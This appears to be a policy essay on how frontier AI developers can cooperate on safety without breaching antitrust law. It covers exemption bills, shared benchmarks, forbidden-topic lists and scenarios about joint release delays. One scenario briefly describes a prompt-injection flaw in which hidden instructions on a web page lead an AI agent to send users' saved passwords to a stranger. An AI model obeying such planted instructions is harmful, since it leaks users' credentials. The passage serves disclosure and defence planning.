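Frontier developers need a way to warn one another about a dangerous model without also discussing when they will launch the next one. Caution currently seems to prevent some useful conversations as well. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is consistent with Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying.

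Meserole's testimony is better evidence that antitrust law deters safety work than Felstead had, because it comes from the person who runs the exchange. But the Forum's members would gain from an antitrust exemption, and the Just Security article was written by people who work with an organization that advised the sponsors of a bill that would create one. In September, however, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

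The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with six kinds of AI security risk. These include help with making biological weapons, loss of human control over a model, and distillation by China or another hostile state. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. It would also have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security. The part on information sharing would not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets, or exchanging prices or costs.

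Developers can't rely on the proposed antitrust exemption yet. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the final text includes it. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland expected in early December that Congress would release that text within days. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January has to start again. Even so, the proposal is a useful guide, because a company that had to prove its purpose in court would need a written scope, limits on who sees which information, and good records.

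### Where AI safety work differs from drug research

In a drug consortium, an outside statistician can often hide who supplied which data. This is harder in AI because there are few frontier developers, and because anyone can put questions to a released model, whereas nobody can rerun a rival's clinical trial. Suppose four developers each test one model on 100 questions about dangerous biology, and the statistician reports only the average score, which is 50. Company A, whose model scored 30, runs the same questions on the models that B and C already sell and gets 40 and 45. The four scores must add up to 200, so A can work out that D's unreleased model scored 85 and that D has a much stronger model coming.

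In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF asks the agencies to restore the 1996 safety zone and to add safe harbors for aggregated, anonymized or older data. The old zone would not help these four developers, because it required at least five contributors. A safe harbor for older data would be more useful, because a model's score is not much of a secret once the developer has released the model and others can run the test themselves, whereas a failed drug trial can stay sensitive for years.

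Developers can also hide the content of some data instead of its source. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank cited by Just Security, suggests that companies fighting distillation could share hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to see whether both received the same suspicious prompt, without showing each other what their customers typed. The hashes match only if the prompts are identical, so someone copying a model can defeat this check by changing a word.

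The timing of a safety test can also reveal when a developer plans to release a model. If a developer books a week with a shared testing team in March, its rivals can guess that it plans to launch in the spring. The team could instead hold a session every month, keep the list of users private, and report each unreleased model's results only to its owner. According to an article in Lawfare, collaboration that requires access to unreleased models may face greater antitrust uncertainty. This arrangement would reduce that uncertainty because no rival would see the model or its results.

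Speed matters more in AI than in most biomarker research. A team comparing blood tests can circulate its agenda a week ahead because frozen samples keep, but attackers may exploit a flaw in a released model within hours. According to Just Security, review by a company's lawyers is slow enough to deter busy researchers from asking for it. Counsel can save time by approving types of warning in advance instead of reading each message before it goes out.

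Drug consortia also expect the FDA to use their results. No American agency has this role in AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models, but Congress has not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill would authorize the center, along with $100 million a year for three years.

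Government reviewers could still become users of a shared test. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The reviewers will need tests, but the order calls for a classified benchmarking process, so a consortium might never learn whether they had adopted its work. For now, an AI project has to show its public benefit in another way, mainly by letting developers outside the group use what it produces. A government scientist who attends meetings can help keep the project useful, but her presence doesn't make an agreement lawful.

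### Which procedures to adopt, change or drop

These differences mostly affect how information moves between companies. The table also reflects the evidence that project review and data controls change conduct more than statements and minutes do. "None" in the last column means that no AI developer is known to have published such a rule, and the decision is inferred from the drug consortia's experience.

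| Procedure | Decision | What an AI project should do | Closest published AI rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Adopt | Name the risks and the permitted uses, so that researchers can tell what belongs to the project. | The Frontier Model Forum has three categories and nine uses. |
| Notification to the government | Adopt for lasting projects, drop for emergencies | File to limit damages. An urgent warning can't wait for the written agreement that a filing requires. | None |
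| Project review | Adopt | Let the project's antitrust counsel refuse a plan. She should ask whether every developer stays free to test more thoroughly and choose its own release date. | None |
| Aggregation | Change | Wait until a model is public, or report its results only to its owner. An average of four models hides too little. | ITIF proposes safe harbors for older data. |
| Clean team | Adopt | Give unreleased models to an outside evaluator, and keep what it learns away from people who plan launches. | The U.S. Senate bill would require recipients to have internal controls. |
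| Topic list | Change | Concentrate on releases, training and computing power, since these reveal the most about a developer's plans. | The U.S. Senate bill excludes exchanges of prices and costs. |
| Circulated agenda | Change | Keep it for planned meetings. Use categories that counsel has already cleared for urgent flaws. | The Frontier Model Forum's categories could serve, though it does not describe them as cleared in advance. |
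| Lawyer at meetings | Change | Have one on call day and night, and in the room when members discuss an incident. | None |
| General opening statement | Drop | Replace it with a sentence or two about the day's particular risk. | None |
| Minutes | Change | Keep them for meetings, and add an automatic log of warnings. | None |
| Objecting and reporting a breach | Adopt | Use the same steps as a drug consortium, but don't cut a company off from safety warnings. | None |

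### A model list of forbidden topics

An AI safety project could give its participants the following list. It covers calls, chat channels and dinners as well as meetings.

| Subject | Do not discuss | You may discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and costs | What your company charges or plans to charge, its discounts, or what its models cost to run | The project's own budget |
| Compute purchases | How many chips your company has ordered, from whom, at what price, or when they will arrive | How much computing power the project needs |
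| Hiring and pay | Salaries, job offers, hiring plans, or whether to recruit from one another | The skills the project needs |
| Training schedules | When a training run starts or ends, or how large it will be | Published facts about released models |
| Release dates | When any company will or should release, delay or withdraw a model | Dates your company has already announced |
| Unreleased capabilities | What a model can do before your company has made that public | Nothing in a meeting. Send a warning through the approved channel. |
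| Customers and suppliers | Whether to serve a particular customer or buy from a particular supplier | Technical signs of an attack, without customers' names |
| Joint limits | Any promise about what a company will build, test or leave alone | Technical recommendations that every company may ignore or exceed |

The bans on boycotts and on exchanging prices and costs match exclusions in the U.S. Senate bill. The more specific rules on AI development are inferred from what rivals could learn. For example, if a company mentions that 100,000 chips will arrive in June, its rivals can estimate when its next large training run might begin.

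The rule on computing power allows joint work because companies may need to buy computing power together for a safety project. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists compute-pooling among the arrangements that AI's high costs are encouraging. Hiring needs its own entry because safety researchers are scarce and often know one another. A promise between two team leaders not to recruit each other's staff can be illegal, even if they mean it as a courtesy. In their inquiry into new guidance, the agencies are also asking about labor collaborations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

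### Four developers build a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose four developers want to know whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They plan a test of 400 questions, each requiring $500 of a biologist's time. A developer working alone would pay $200,000, while four sharing the work would pay $50,000 each. Working together would also let them give all four models the same test, and smaller developers could use it too. That is a better reason to collaborate than the saving, since companies of this size can easily afford either amount.

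The agreement should cover writing, checking and updating the questions for two years. It should leave out what a developer must do if its model scores badly. If the four developers promised not to release any model that scored above 60, they would be limiting output, and the project's antitrust counsel should remove that clause. Each developer can set its own threshold instead.

Counsel should also consider what the companies might lose by working together. If all four rely on one shared test, they could all miss the same dangers, whereas separate tests would probably miss different ones. The agreement should let members keep their own tests and go beyond the shared one, just as the German carmakers should have remained free to clean exhaust better than the law required.

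Drug consortia reassure outsiders by publishing their results, but this team can't safely publish its test questions, which could point readers toward dangerous knowledge and let developers train their models to pass. An outside evaluator should hold the questions and run the test for any developer on the same terms. Equal access matters because, as Just Security points out, the Forum has no startups among its members and SpaceXAI doesn't belong either. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in The Indian Express to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". The team could address part of his objection by asking outside developers to comment before it revises the test.

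The four should notify the government after signing, to qualify for the limit on damages. Just Security expects this protection to be generally unavailable for AI security work, because formal contracts often don't suit such work. They don't suit a quick call between researchers, but a two-year project that pays biologists and an evaluator needs a contract anyway.

At the first working meeting, the agenda lists 30 questions on which the biologists disagree. The team has tried them only on released models. D's scientist says, "Our new model gets all of those right." The project manager interrupts, reminds everyone to discuss only released models, and moves to the next question. The minutes identify each dropped question only by number, to avoid spreading dangerous details, and give the reason for dropping it. They also record that the manager stopped a remark about an unreleased model, but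 don't repeat what was said.

The project's counsel then asks everyone who heard the remark to keep it confidential. A drug company would next keep the listener out of decisions about the competing product. If an AI developer did the same, it could lose safety advice, because the same scientist may advise on whether a model is safe to release. B should let its scientist keep reporting whether B's own model passes its safety tests, but exclude her from decisions about launch dates and prices until D's model is public. Her exclusion may last only weeks, while a drug scientist might have to stay out of a program for years.

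### A serious flaw that cannot wait

Suppose A's security staff discover at 7 p.m. on a Saturday that instructions hidden in a web page can make its AI agent send a user's saved passwords to a stranger. They try the same page on rivals' released agents and find the same flaw in three of them.

Most of the legal work has to happen months earlier, when the members' lawyers agree on categories of warning and a short form for sending them. The Forum's category for vulnerabilities would fit this flaw. The form has fields for what the flaw does, which released products have it, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, but none for launch dates, customers or sales. A trained employee can send the form without calling a lawyer if it covers only released products and names no customers. Anything about an unreleased model goes first to the channel's lawyer on call, who should answer within half an hour.

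The Frontier Model Forum does not describe such a form, but it warns in its brief that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody is assigned to receive it. Each company should therefore name at least two security employees and make sure one of them is always reachable.

At 7:40, A sends the form simultaneously to every developer with an affected product, including those outside the Forum, because telling only its partners would give them a head start. By 9, engineers from the four companies are comparing fixes on a call. A recommends that each company switch off its agent's access to saved passwords until it has a fix. This is technical advice that each company can reject. If B's engineer asks the others to promise to switch off access together so that nobody loses customers, the host should stop her and say that each company has to decide for itself.

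The system logs the form, the time and the recipients. The host writes a short note after the call, and the channel's lawyer reads the log and the note on Monday. If the form contained something it shouldn't have, she can keep one copy, ask the recipients to delete theirs, and then change the form to prevent the same mistake.

A warning to rivals doesn't replace any report that A owes a government. The Frontier Model Forum treats the two separately in its brief, and warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. A could also contact Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cybersecurity issues discovered by AI, which the White House announced in July 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Gold Eagle might reach companies that A doesn't know are at risk, but it's unclear whether it would accept a report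 of a flaw in an AI product if people rather than AI had found the flaw.

The antitrust risk is low because the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats fits this flaw well. The U.S. Senate bill might not add much protection. Under its definition, vulnerability to unauthorized access counts only if it creates a substantial risk of a much larger harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, or if the access would benefit a hostile state. Stolen passwords could lead to either, but A might have trouble proving it.

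A breach could come from someone who wasn't on the call. Suppose B fixes its agent on Sunday, and on Monday its sales staff tell A's customers about the flaw and offer them a discount to switch. None of the Forum's nine permitted uses covers sales. Cutting B off from future warnings would leave its users exposed to the next flaw, so the agreement should instead require B to replace the employees who passed on the information and let an outside auditor check its controls. Until the auditor is satisfied, B could receive each fix with only the detail it needs to protect its users.

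### When the talk turns to delaying a release

Suppose the four companies meet a week later to review what happened. C's scientist says nobody should release a new agent until somebody solves the problem of hidden instructions. B's scientist replies that B will wait if C does.

C gave an opinion about safety, although it touched on a forbidden topic. B made an offer, and if anyone accepts it, the companies will have agreed to limit what they sell. A lawyer can stop the discussion, but neither her attendance nor an approved agenda can make that agreement lawful.

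Careful drafting doesn't solve the problem either. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an effective pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for companies that cheat. Those same features establish that the companies have an agreement and what its terms are.

A promise that one company makes alone can develop into an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to agree to its help. The arrangement might then become an agreement to restrict output.

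The host should therefore end the discussion at once. Each of the other companies should say that it makes its own release decisions, and the minutes should record the objections. If the project's written scope already excludes release decisions, the host can cite that rule without having to argue about whether a delay would be wise.

The project's counsel can't approve a joint delay, but she can explain that the companies may lawfully join in asking Congress for a law that requires pauses. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to lobby together for legislation, even if the legislation would hurt their competitors. Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution.

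Informal encouragement from an official does not protect competitors from antitrust liability for an agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their program to support gasoline prices. The Court held that such tacit approval would give them no immunity. A request from a government AI institute would not protect a pact among developers either. A company can still agree to a government's request on its own. According to Just Security, OpenAI did this in 2026 when it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

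The U.S. Senate bill would let companies agree to postpone a release if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of the listed risks. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to get approval, wait for an answer or set an end date. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

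Just Security's conclusion that the bill's safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely seems too confident. The express exclusions for price-fixing and dividing markets apply only to information sharing, so the provision on delays depends heavily on the companies' purpose. Purpose is hard to judge when a delay also helps whichever company is behind. The notices would also be confidential, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn why several products were late. Congress could improve the provision by requiring an end date and a short public summary, and by giving the Antitrust Division a week or two to object, except in emergencies.

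Honest companies would face uncertainty too, because they would have to prove that any other purpose was insubstantial. The exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still treat a joint delay as a restriction by object, so developers that sell in Europe would need permission there as well.

Suppose everyone objects properly to B's offer, but two weeks later B and C each postpone a new agent. A plaintiff would cite the meeting as evidence of an agreement. As after the remark about the dropped compound, people who did not attend the meeting should have made each decision and recorded their reasons, such as a failed internal test. D's test results may be bad too, and its managers may be tempted to launch on schedule just to avoid looking like part of a pact. D's lawyer should tell them that they are free to delay for their own reasons and that they should record those reasons.
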